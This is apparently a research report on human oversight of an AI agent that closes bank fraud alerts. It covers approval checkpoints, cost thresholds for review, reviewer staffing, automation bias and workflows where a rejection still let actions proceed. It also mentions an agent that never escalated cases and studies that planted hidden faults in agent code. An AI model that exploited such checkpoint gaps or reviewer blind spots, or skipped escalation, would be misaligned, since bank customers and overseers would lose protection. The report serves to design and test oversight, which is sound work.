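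The first thing to consider about a step is whether it can be undone, because that determines whether a later check can still help. Safin and Balta put payments in their highest-risk class of actions because undoing a payment is costly. They also suggest making other actions reversible by having the agent save a draft that takes effect only when a person commits it.

The larger the payment, the more a mistaken release loses. About 0.3% of the alerts that the example bank's agent closes are fraud, so releasing a £4,000 transfer without human review carries an expected loss of about £12. If a review costs £5 and the reviewer catches every fraud, review pays for itself on payments above roughly £1,670. If the reviewer catches only half, that threshold doubles. A thief can get around a per-payment limit by splitting £4,000 into 40 payments of £100, so the agent also needs a limit on the total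 it can release for each customer.

A decision about a small payment can have a large effect on the customer. A wrongly blocked £60 payment might be somebody's last chance to top up an electricity meter. Some decisions, such as confirming or clearing a sanctions match, also create legal duties or penalties that don't depend on the sum involved.

A new kind of fraud is a reason to involve a person even when the agent seems confident, because the agent's past accuracy is weak evidence of how well it will handle fraud it hasn't seen before. The agent may not recognise that a case is new, so software should check this independently of the agent, for instance by searching the library for similar cases.

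A checkpoint is useful only if a person can decide in time. Nobody can review a card payment while the customer waits at the till, so people can only set the rules for it in advance.

### Six decisions at a bank

Applying these criteria to six common actions gives the following starting point, which rests on reasoning and not on experiments.

| Action | Can the bank undo it? | Time available | Who should decide |
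|---|---|---|---|
| Release a held payment | Rarely, once the money has moved on | Minutes to hours | A person if the amount is large or the case is new |
| Hold a payment | Yes, apart from harm caused by the delay | Seconds | The agent, for a limited time |
| Close an alert | In theory | Minutes to weeks | The agent for small, familiar cases; otherwise a person |
| Freeze an account | Yes, apart from harm to the customer | Minutes during a theft | A person, after a short partial block if necessary |
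| File a suspicious-activity report | No | Days or weeks | A person |
| Change a threshold | Only for future payments | Usually days | A person, after a test |

Holding a payment and releasing it need different rules. A mistaken hold delays the customer, while a mistaken release may cost the whole £4,000. A hold also gives a person the chance to decide. So the agent can have a tool for holding transfers but not one for releasing them. The hold needs an expiry time, and the bank has to decide in advance what happens if nobody has looked at the case by then.

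The limits on an agent should depend on an action's effect, not on its name. Closing an alert about a held transfer may release the money, so an agent without permission to release a £4,000 payment could still release it this way. Anyone can reopen a closed alert, but almost nobody will, because the example bank's agent closes about 90,000 a day.

Freezing an account is technically easy to reverse, but the customer may miss a rent payment or be unable to buy food in the meantime. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents in companies, lists permanently blocking a bank account as an example of an action that needs human approval. But a thief could empty the account while the agent waits for approval. As a compromise, the agent could block large outgoing transfers for an hour while an investigator looks at the case, so the customer can still buy groceries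 with the card.

A suspicious-activity report is the easiest of the six to assign to a person, because it names someone to the authorities, the bank can't meaningfully take it back, and the bank has days to prepare it. The agent can still do much of the work. OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a demonstration on synthetic data in which a model proposes an assessment of a money-laundering alert and ordinary code verifies its claims. A qualified person then decides whether drafting may begin, and the system cannot file anything. Asking that person before the report is drafted seems wise, because a finished report could make the conclusion look more settled than it is.

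Changing a threshold affects far more payments than any other action on the list. If a change lowered the classifier's recall from 90% to 85%, the example bank would miss another 500 frauds a day, and no individual case would look wrong. The agent can suggest a change but should have no tool for making one. A person should replay recent traffic with the new setting before approving it. For emergencies such as a wave of attacks, the bank can approve a stricter setting in advance and let the software switch to it.

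### When "reject" doesn't stop the payment

A checkpoint can look correct in the workflow graph and still fail when the software runs. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 59 public workflows built with the automation tool n8n, comparing what happened after "approve" and after "reject". Four went ahead after a rejection. Three sent a message to a customer, queued a video or published a post without reading the person's answer. The fourth followed its rejection path but recorded the status as "approved".

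An action may not run even after a person approves it. In the CrewAI framework, 336 of 672 approved actions never happened. The software had stored each approval, but after certain pauses it didn't put the approved step back in the queue. At a bank, this could leave a customer's transfer on hold for hours after an investigator had released it, even though the log showed that the investigator had done everything right.

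A third fault was acting on outdated approvals. In simulated banking tests on another framework, Agno, a person approved a transfer on the condition that a minimum balance remained in the account. Another payment then used up the money. The approved transfer still went through in all four cases with each of the three models tested. Deng and colleagues chose their tests to expose faults, so these rates don't show how common the problems are in live systems.

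The remedy for out-of-date approvals is to tie each one to an exact payment, amount and payee, and to recheck the conditions just before acting. If anything has changed, the approval lapses and the case goes back to the person.

A bank can test the checkpoints in its isolated environment by running each one four times. The tester approves one copy of the case, rejects another, leaves a third unanswered until it times out, and approves a fourth just before changing the account balance. The tester then checks whether money moved in the stand-in payment system, because the workflow's log may record a rejection even if the payment went through.

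## Which cases should reviewers get, and how many can they handle?

Every human review costs money, so a bank needs a rule for choosing which cases reviewers see and enough reviewers to handle them.

### A rule based on costs

Suppose a missed fraud costs a bank £500, a wrong block costs £20 in lost fees and complaints, and a review costs £5. Suppose also that reviewers always decide correctly. For a payment with fraud probability $p$, the average cost in pounds of each choice is:

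$$\text{release: } 500p \qquad \text{block: } 20(1-p) \qquad \text{review: } 5$$

| Fraud probability | Release | Block | Review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | £2.50 | £19.90 | £5 | Release |
| 5% | £25 | £19 | £5 | Review |
| 90% | £450 | £2 | £5 | Block |

Releasing a case is better than reviewing it when $500p$ is less than 5, or when the fraud probability is below 1%. Blocking is better than reviewing when $20(1-p)$ is less than 5, or when the probability is above 75%. Cases between these thresholds should go to a person.

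A bank with no reviewers would have to either release or block each payment. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, use a formula from the computer scientist Charles Elkan that gives the best threshold $t$ for that choice:

$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{\text{cost of a wrong block}}{\text{cost of a missed fraud}} = \frac{20}{500}$$

Here $t$ is about 3.8%. At that probability, releasing and blocking each cost about £19 on average, so a £5 review is well worth buying, but a £20 review never would be.

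The £500 is an average, and the bank can do better by using the actual amount at risk in each case. Review pays for itself once the fraud probability reaches about 0.13% for the £4,000 transfer and about 8% for a £60 payment.

### When the scores or the reviewers are wrong

The rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 2% of the payments that score 2% turn out to be fraud. Suppose 10,000 payments score 0.8% but 3% of them are fraudulent. Based on the scores, the expected loss is £40,000 from 80 frauds, so the rule releases them all. The bank loses £150,000, whereas reviewing every payment would have cost £50,000.

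Scores can also be too high. If engineers train a classifier on data in which half the payments are fraudulent, and don't correct for that, it will overestimate fraud in live traffic and send far too many cases to reviewers. A bank can check calibration by grouping old payments by score and counting the frauds in each group. It can check an agent's recommendations the same way, by counting how often past cases with each recommendation turned out to be fraud. Gabani examined 18 sources on fraud and investigation, and none reported evidence on calibration.

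Reviewers make mistakes too, and this changes the rule more than one might expect. If a reviewer catches a share $s$ of frauds and wrongly blocks a share $w$ of legitimate payments, the average cost of a review becomes:

$$5 + 500p(1-s) + 20(1-p)w$$

Nobody seems to have published good figures for $s$ and $w$. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *PixSim*, a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system Pix, had to assume them. In their simulator, analysts stop 85% of the account takeovers they review but only 55% of scams in which a thief persuades the victim to pay, and they wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments. Putting those figures into the formula gives:

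| Reviewer | Release below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 1.0% | 75% |
| Catches 95% of frauds, wrongly blocks 3% | 1.2% | 32% |
| Catches 85%, wrongly blocks 3% | 1.3% | 15% |
| Catches 55%, wrongly blocks 3% | 2.0% | 5.9% |

With the weakest reviewer, the range worth reviewing almost disappears. Under the rule, the bank blocks payments above 5.9% without review, even though most of those just above that limit are legitimate. This happens because £20 is a low estimate of what a wrong block costs. At £100, the same reviewer's upper limit would be 29%. A bank that gets a strange result from this rule should check its cost estimates first, especially for harm to customers that never appears in its accounts.

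### Staffing the queue

The example bank's agent leaves 18,720 alerts a day for people to review. If each reviewer can handle 42 a day, or one every ten minutes for seven hours, the bank needs 446 reviewers on duty each day. Reviewers are needed every day of the year, so if each person works 220 days a year, the bank has to employ about 740.

A team of 446 can complete 18,732 reviews a day, 12 more than it receives. If the classifier's false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, perhaps because customers have started using a new instalment service, 20,718 alerts a day will reach the team, even with the agent still closing 90% of the false alerts. The backlog will then grow by 1,986 a day and reach almost 60,000 after 30 days.

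If the false-positive rate then returned to 1%, the team would need more than 13 years to clear the backlog with its 12 spare reviews a day. To clear it in a month, the team would need another 47 reviewers. The agent's performance matters just as much. If it closed 85% of false alerts instead of 90%, with the classifier unchanged, another 4,995 cases a day would go to human review, enough work for 119 reviewers.

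Daily alert totals also don't show which hours are busiest. A Brazilian bank can hold a suspicious Pix payment for 30 minutes during the day and 60 at night. In Zeimarani and colleagues' simulator, the payment goes through if no analyst has decided by then. With the same number of analysts at all hours, 52% of alerts under one fixed rule expired without a decision. When the researchers scheduled the same total analyst hours to match the daily pattern of alerts, only 2% expired. Changing the schedule is also far cheaper than hiring. However, the researchers also assumed a median review time of six minutes, so a real bank shouldn't expect exactly these results.

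Review teams need some slack even with a good rota, because alerts don't arrive evenly. The simulator's standard team is busy 80% of the time. The example bank would need about 560 reviewers on duty to have the same slack.

### When there are more alerts than reviews

A bank with a growing backlog can raise its thresholds, add staff or hold payments for longer.

**Raising thresholds** works immediately. The bank stops reviewing the least suspicious cases and lets the agent or the software release them. This risks missing more fraud, and how much more depends on how well the bank can rank its cases. Suppose it closes 1,986 alerts a day unread. If those are the lowest-ranked alerts and 2% are fraudulent, it misses about 40 frauds a day. If it picks them at random, it misses about 837, because 42% of the queue is fraud.

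It may be cheaper to skip review for the cases at the top of the queue instead. If 95% of the 1,986 most suspicious payments are fraud, blocking them all wrongly blocks about 99 customers. At £20 each, that costs about £2,000, compared with nearly £10,000 for the reviews. The bank would still have to give those customers a quick way to get their payments released.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that pass cases to busy experts, and points out that when capacity is limited, the cost of passing on a case depends on the current state of the system. The routing rule can include this changing cost. When the team is full, a review costs more than £5 because it displaces another. If the bank prices a review at £10, it releases cases with a fraud probability below 2% and blocks those above 50%. It can raise the price until the team can handle the number of cases it receives,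 then lower it when the queue clears.

A rule that responds to the queue isn't always better, though. Zeimarani and colleagues found that, with a full team, a fixed rule that blocked the highest-scoring payments led to lower fraud losses than one that raised its alert threshold as the queue grew. That advantage disappeared with half the team. A bank should therefore test its rules at the staffing levels it may actually have, including when many reviewers are out sick.

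Adding staff keeps the thresholds where they are, but recruitment and training take time, and rushed recruits make mistakes. Asking the existing team to work faster looks like a small change, since the example bank would only need to cut each review from ten minutes to nine. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI output where mistakes are expensive, recommends that a firm use its own records to plot error rates against daily workload, then keep the workload below the point where errors start to rise. It also notes that if demand keeps compounding, a firm can only postpone the choice between reviewing less carefully and reviewing fewer cases. If the example bank's alerts grew by 5% a month, it would need about 800 reviewers on duty after a year instead of 446.

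**Holding payments for longer** avoids a hasty decision, but it delays legitimate payments and may break a legal time limit. It also helps only temporarily, because the example backlog would use up an extra day of holding time in less than ten days. After 30 days, a new case would wait more than three days if reviewers took the oldest cases first. Reviewers should probably take held payments first, starting with those closest to their time limit, and then alerts about completed payments.

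The limit matters most for instant payments because the money is hard to get back. In 2025, Pix's recovery system returned about 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims. In one case from the Brazilian central bank, thieves passed the money on within two to four minutes.

### Assigning cases to people

The cost rule is a form of selective prediction, in which a model decides only the cases it is confident about and leaves the rest. It usually makes more mistakes as it decides more cases. A bank can plot this by ranking labelled cases by confidence and measuring the error rate on the top half, then the top 60%, and so on. If the agent's error rate is 0.5% when it decides 80% of cases and 1.5% when it decides 90%, the bank can weigh the extra mistakes against the reviews it would save.

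Since an agent may never choose to escalate, as Sharma's didn't, the bank needs a separate measure of confidence, such as a calibrated score.

Selective prediction also doesn't account for who will do the review. Learning to defer estimates how likely the model and each reviewer are to be right about a case, then sends the case to whichever is most likely to be right. If one reviewer were the most accurate on every case, this method would send that person every case, so practical versions also need workload limits.

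Suppose Ana correctly judges 95% of stolen-card cases and 90% of scam cases, while Ben correctly judges 90% and 60%. Each has time for one more case, and one of each kind is waiting. If the software assigns the card case first, it chooses Ana because she is the better reviewer, and Ben gets the scam. On average, they judge 1.55 of the two cases correctly. If Ben takes the card case and Ana takes the scam, the average rises to 1.80. To find the better arrangement reliably, the software has to consider both cases together.

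Researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai built the FiFAR dataset to test such methods. It contains a million synthetic bank account applications, so it covers account-opening fraud, not payment fraud. It also includes 50 simulated analysts with different skills and biases, limits on how many cases each can take, and absences of up to half the team. The simplest method automatically declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, assigned the next highest to analysts at random until they reached their limits, and accepted the rest.

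That simple method had the lowest loss, a weighted count of mistakes, when the team included all types of analyst. Its loss was between 746 and 768, compared with 765 to 790 for two methods that predicted each analyst's errors and 918 for the classifier alone. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to predict the analysts' mistakes well. When all the analysts had simpler habits, such as relying on only a few details, the better of the two error-predicting methods usually had the lowest loss.

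Feedzai's next method did better. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) trained a single model to predict the whole team's mistakes. They used only one analyst's decision per case, which is all a real bank would have. The software then assigned cases to minimize the predicted cost of wrong decisions while keeping within each analyst's limit. On the same kind of applications, with teams of nine simulated analysts, this reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%. The method beat its main rival in five of six scenarios, and the sixth was inconclusive.

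Neither experiment used real analysts, whose accuracy changes as they get tired or gain experience. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) tries to account for changing knowledge by estimating each decision-maker's ability while assigning work. It says most earlier methods learn from a fixed set of past decisions.

Case assignment can also be unfair to staff. If the software sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that person's error rate will rise and may look worse than a colleague's. The Feedzai researchers recommend giving every analyst some random cases, so that managers can compare people on similar work and the software can update its estimates.

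### Setting a limit on mistakes

A bank may prefer to decide the most fraud it will accept and calculate the threshold from that limit. Conformal risk control does this using a set of labelled cases. *CORA* (2026) applies it to agents that operate mobile apps, to limit the share of executed actions that are harmful.

Suppose the bank has 10,000 labelled alerts and wants no more than 0.2% of all alerts to be frauds that the software closes. If a threshold would have closed $k$ of the frauds in the sample, it is acceptable when:

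$$\frac{k+1}{10{,}000+1} \le 0.002$$

This allows a $k$ of up to 19, so the bank picks the highest threshold that closes no more than 19 frauds. The added 1 accounts for the possibility that the next case is a fraud. On average, new alerts will then stay within the limit, which is about 218 closed frauds a day for the example bank.

The guarantee holds only if new cases differ from the labelled ones by chance alone. Fraud changes, so this condition may not be met. Zeimarani and colleagues point out that the missing labels on blocked payments also undermine the guarantee.

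In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Jie Deng (2026) proves that no method can determine today's fraud risk from past records alone. Two banks could have identical records up to today, yet every payment the software released this morning could be legitimate at one and fraudulent at the other. Because the labels haven't arrived, any method must give both banks the same answer. To draw any conclusion about today's risk, a bank has to assume a limit on how fast the risk can change.

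Deng's method makes that assumption explicit. It calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate from past checks and adds an allowance that grows with their age. If the total exceeds the bank's limit, people keep reviewing the cases. In an example using a public dataset of online payments, reviewers had checked 6,643 payments below a certain score and found 85 frauds. The upper estimate was 1.906%, just under the limit of 2%, so the software could approve payments below that score. The checks were 15 days old on average, so the total would have exceeded the limit if the bank had assumed that risk could rise by even 0.01 percentage points a day.

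The right allowance is hard to choose. In simulations with rising risk and no allowance, the method approved unsafe automation in up to 99.96% of runs. A large allowance is safer but can remove most of the benefit. On the online-payment data, the software handled 84.4% of payments with no allowance, but only 5.4% when the assumed daily rise was 2.5% of the limit.

### Why people must also see closed alerts

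The example bank's reviewers see only the alerts that the agent escalates. They can discover that an escalated alert was harmless, but they never see the 270 frauds a day that the agent wrongly closes. Victims' reports of those frauds arrive late.

The bank therefore needs to send reviewers a random sample of closed alerts as well. Checking 2% would mean reviewing about 1,800 alerts a day, which would take 43 more reviewers. They would find five or six frauds a day if they recognised every one. After 30 days they would have found about 160, enough to estimate the agent's daily misses to within about 15%. If the misses doubled, a week of checks would find about 76 frauds instead of 38.

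The sample has to be random because checking only the most suspicious closed alerts would reveal little about the rest. A new scam may look ordinary to both the classifier and the agent. The bank can still check large payments more often if it knows each alert's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Amounts matter because, among automatically approved payments in one card dataset, Deng found that fraud's share of the total value was about three times its share of the number of payments.

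These checks use the same people as the ordinary queue, but having fewer checks doesn't always save work. Deng tested several rates on the online-payment data, with labels arriving after three days:

| Share of payments checked at random | Share of all payments that people review |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At 5%, there was too little evidence to let the software decide many payments it could have handled, so people had to decide them. Above 10%, the extra checks took more time than they saved. The best rate differed between datasets, and the checks were simulated on old records, so a bank would have to find its own best rate.

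Average workload was again a poor guide to staffing. On the card dataset, people had to review 46% of payments on average but all of them in at least 5% of the hours tested, so a bank staffed for the average would have fallen behind.

### The backlogs at Coinbase and Block

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) has penalised two large firms that had more alerts than their staff could handle. The alerts were for money laundering, so they didn't hold up payments, which meant the backlogs could grow for a long time.

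At the end of 2021, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old. NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2023) attributes the backlog to a shortage of compliance staff and the company's failure to predict or manage the growing number of alerts. Coinbase's customers made 25 times as many transactions in November 2021 as in January 2020.

Coinbase hired more than 1,000 contractors to clear the backlog, and in April 2022 it told the regulator that the backlog was gone. But it couldn't adequately train so many people, and it didn't properly track who attended training. The contractors' own quality checks didn't always meet Coinbase's standards, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing them.

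An outside audit firm later sampled the work of three contractors who had cleared about 73,000 alerts between them. More than half of the sampled alerts failed the quality check. The failure rate was 96% for one contractor, in a sample of 186 alerts of one kind, and 73% in a sample from another. Coinbase decided to review about 52,000 alerts again. NYDFS found cases of possible money laundering and drug trafficking that Coinbase had initially missed because of the backlog, though a failed check doesn't necessarily mean a missed crime.

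Coinbase's own reviews had found serious problems by March 2022, but it didn't hire the audit firm until May and got the results in July. Checking a random sample of each contractor's work from the first week would have cost much less than repeating 52,000 reviews. Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend at least another $50 million on compliance within two years. These sums also covered other failures, including poor checks on customers.

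Block, which runs the payment app Cash App, built up its backlog more slowly. The backlog grew from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, according to NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025). Falling behind by about 200 alerts a day for two years would produce that increase. NYDFS attributes the growth partly to Block's failure to predict how customer growth would affect alerts and staffing, and partly to new monitoring tools that generated more alerts. A firm can estimate how many alerts a new tool will add by first running it in shadow mode and counting them.

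Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to report it. Between February 2021 and September 2022, Block took an average of 70 days after an alert to begin a case investigation and 129 days after the alert to file a report with the authorities. Some reports took more than a year. Block paid $40 million for the backlog and several other failures, and had to accept an independent monitor for at least a year. The monitor's tasks include assessing whether Block's changes will prevent another backlog.

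A later settlement concerned payment fraud more directly. In July 2026, New York and a coalition of other authorities secured $45 million from Block over Cash App. According to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $45 Million from Block for Enabling Fraud* (2026), the company had advertised "cutting edge" fraud detection but lacked a consistent system for it and had no functioning fraud hotline. Without a hotline, a firm loses many of the victims' reports it could use to identify the frauds it missed.

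## Do human reviewers catch the agent's errors?

Reviewers catch some of an agent's errors and miss many others. One reason is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. They may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Few experiments have tested fraud analysts, and those seem to have used classifiers rather than agents that write a rationale. Most research on advice from language models has tested doctors and programmers.

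### Fraud analysts with scores and explanations

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional fraud analysts to accept or decline real payments to an online retailer. All the payments had middling classifier scores, the range the retailer sends to human reviewers, and the researchers chose the sample so that half were fraudulent. The analysts worked first from the payment details alone, then with the classifier's score added, and finally with an explanation as well, which listed the six inputs that had affected the score most.

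The score made the analysts faster but lowered their accuracy from 62% to 51%, barely better than chance. The explanations restored only part of the lost accuracy.

A second experiment with the same analysts and retailer reversed that result. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) kept the fraud rate at 15%, its real level for that band, and let the analysts escalate payments to a senior colleague. They also added a placebo "explanation" made of randomly chosen inputs.

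| Experiment | What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (50% fraud) | Payment details | 62% | 36% | 60 seconds |
| | Details and score | 51% | 25% | 45 seconds |
| | Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 43–50 seconds |
| 2022 (15% fraud) | Payment details | 77% | 49% | 79 seconds |
| | Details and score | 82% | 49% | 51 seconds |
| | Details, score and explanation | 81–83% | 38–41% | 58–67 seconds |
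| | Details, score and random explanation | 83% | 39% | 56 seconds |

The researchers suggest that analysts who expect little fraud may do worse when half the payments are fraudulent. If so, a bank that tests with an artificial mix of cases can reach the wrong conclusion. Practice may also have affected the results, because in both experiments the analysts got the score only after working without it.

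Accuracy is a poor measure here, because approving every payment in the second experiment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. The analysts caught about half the frauds with or without the score, and the score made no significant difference to the money lost through wrong decisions. The score did make them more decisive, cutting escalations from 5.9% of payments to 2.2%.

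The explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions, and random inputs worked about as well as real ones. The lower catch rates with explanations could be due to chance, since each condition had only about 75 frauds. Yet the analysts said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions when they had a real explanation, and 24% when they had only the score.

When they could see the score, the analysts caught 49% of frauds and wrongly declined 12% of legitimate payments. At those rates, the cost rule for choosing which cases to review would justify review only when the probability of fraud is between about 3.0% and 4.6%, assuming a review costs £5, a fraud £500 and a wrong block £20. The result comes from three people reviewing one retailer's hardest payments from 2019, so it is a weak basis for any bank's policy, but it is a good reason for a bank to measure its own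 reviewers.

### Wrong advice from a language model

An agent's written rationale may well be more persuasive than a list of six inputs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Several trials have measured the harm from wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The scores cover all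 six cases, so the effect on the three with flawed advice was probably about twice as large.

Experience helps reviewers catch an AI's errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms classified correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. A bank's reviewers will have the same reason to trust a good agent.

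Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's answers with sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

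In 48 of the decisions, though, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians who thought that none of the sources supported the model kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that at least one source did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and a physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. But the result suggests that a genuine record attached to a wrong conclusion may still persuade a reviewer. Banks will want to rely on software to confirm that every record an agent cites exists, and that check would not catch this kind of error.

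Warnings can reduce the harm from wrong AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, which combined the ratings of three models from different families. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. A bank could give its reviewers the same warnings, though the light would be green for any mistake that all the models share.

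Some evidence is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help, and found no sign that doctors who had help copied the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison doesn't show what the doctors would have done with wrong advice.

AI help seems to work best when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance in such cases. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), for example, reviewers of debt cases had to judge specific requirements, such as the date of the last payment, and the assistant cited its evidence for each one. With its help they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and over 25% faster. A fraud reviewer could work similarly, because "has this customer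 paid this account before?" is much easier to check than "is this payment fraudulent?"

### Errors that reviewers rarely see

A better agent makes fewer errors, and people often miss things they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this at a working breast-cancer screening service. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal queue of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, but seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists.

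At the example bank, this would mainly affect the random checks on closed alerts, because only 0.3% of the alerts the agent closes are fraud, compared with nearly half of those it escalates. If reviewers check 1,800 closed alerts a day and miss 30% of the frauds among them, they will find about 3.8 instead of 5.4. The bank would then estimate that the agent wrongly closes about 190 frauds a day, when the true figure is 270.

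Adding more reviewers to each case may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells in images. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51% of those cells. A majority vote among seven students did even worse, because voting increases errors when most of the voters are wrong.

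The same researchers had more success with feedback. On a medical labelling platform, they mixed in test images with known answers and told people whether they had labelled those correctly. When half of the test images were positive instead of 20%, people missed fewer positives among the other images, 20% of which were positive in both cases.

This kind of remedy can also cause more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a simulation of screening, fake targets helped people find more real ones but nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including using pairs of searchers and making people respond more slowly. The only one that helped was giving people bursts of searches in which targets were common and they received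 feedback, and this raised false alarms too. All these studies used images, so the effect on people who read payment records could be larger or smaller.

### Fatigue and familiarity

In some jobs, people miss more when they are tired. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security-research centre, cites a study of airport X-ray screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of this work at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes. A fraud reviewer who spends ten minutes reading each case has a very different job, so a bank shouldn't simply adopt the 20-minute limit.

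Time pressure may make errors larger without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). That rate stayed about the same under time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth.

Reviewers may also become less careful as they get used to an agent. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The reviewers may have become careless, but the agents may also have improved,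 and the study did not directly measure code quality.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks to do with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, they planted a hidden fault in the agent's code that passed the automatic checks. The participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases.

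An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Advanced programmers caught 57% of hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same is true of fraud review, a bank should look for reviewers who know fraud well.

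### Putting known errors in the queue

A bank can test its reviewers much as Evans and colleagues tested radiologists. Testers take old cases with confirmed outcomes, change the identifying details, and attach a finding with the wrong verdict and a convincing rationale. They add these cases to the ordinary queue. Software must prevent the reviewer's decisions on them from affecting real payments, and a stand-in must answer if the reviewer tries to phone the customer.

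The test cases should include frauds that the agent calls legitimate and legitimate payments that it calls fraud. In others, the agent should be right, so that the bank can also see how often reviewers reject correct findings. Staff should know that test cases exist, but not which ones they are. After each decision on a test case, the software can reveal the answer, giving reviewers feedback they would otherwise get weeks later or never. Many airports already test their screeners this way, by adding fictional threats to X-ray images of bags.

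If each of the example bank's 446 reviewers gets one test case a day, the tests take up 2.4% of the team's time, equivalent to about 11 reviewers. This produces more than 3,000 results a week, enough to compare catch rates by type of fraud or hour of the shift. Measuring individual reviewers takes much longer, because someone who normally catches 70% of errors could easily catch anywhere from 10 to 18 of the first 20.

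Too many test frauds would make reviewers more alert than usual, because they would see errors more often. One test fraud in every 42 cases would be far too many among closed alerts, where only about one in 334 is a real fraud. Adding six test frauds a day to the 1,800 daily random checks would roughly double the fraud rate in those checks and still give 180 test results a month.

The bank also needs to know how many errors people miss without an agent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 scientific peer reviewers found only about a third of ten major errors. The bank can separate the agent's influence from ordinary human error by giving some reviewers a test case with the agent's wrong finding and others the same case without it. Like fault injection, this test covers only errors that somebody thought to include.

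### Second reviews and first judgements

In a blind second review, another person decides the case without seeing the first reviewer's verdict or the agent's finding. A disagreement shows that at least one reviewer is wrong, or that the bank's guidance is unclear. Agreement is weaker evidence because both reviewers may make the same mistake, as many of the students looking at blood cells did. Repeating 5% of the example bank's reviews would take about 22 reviewers.

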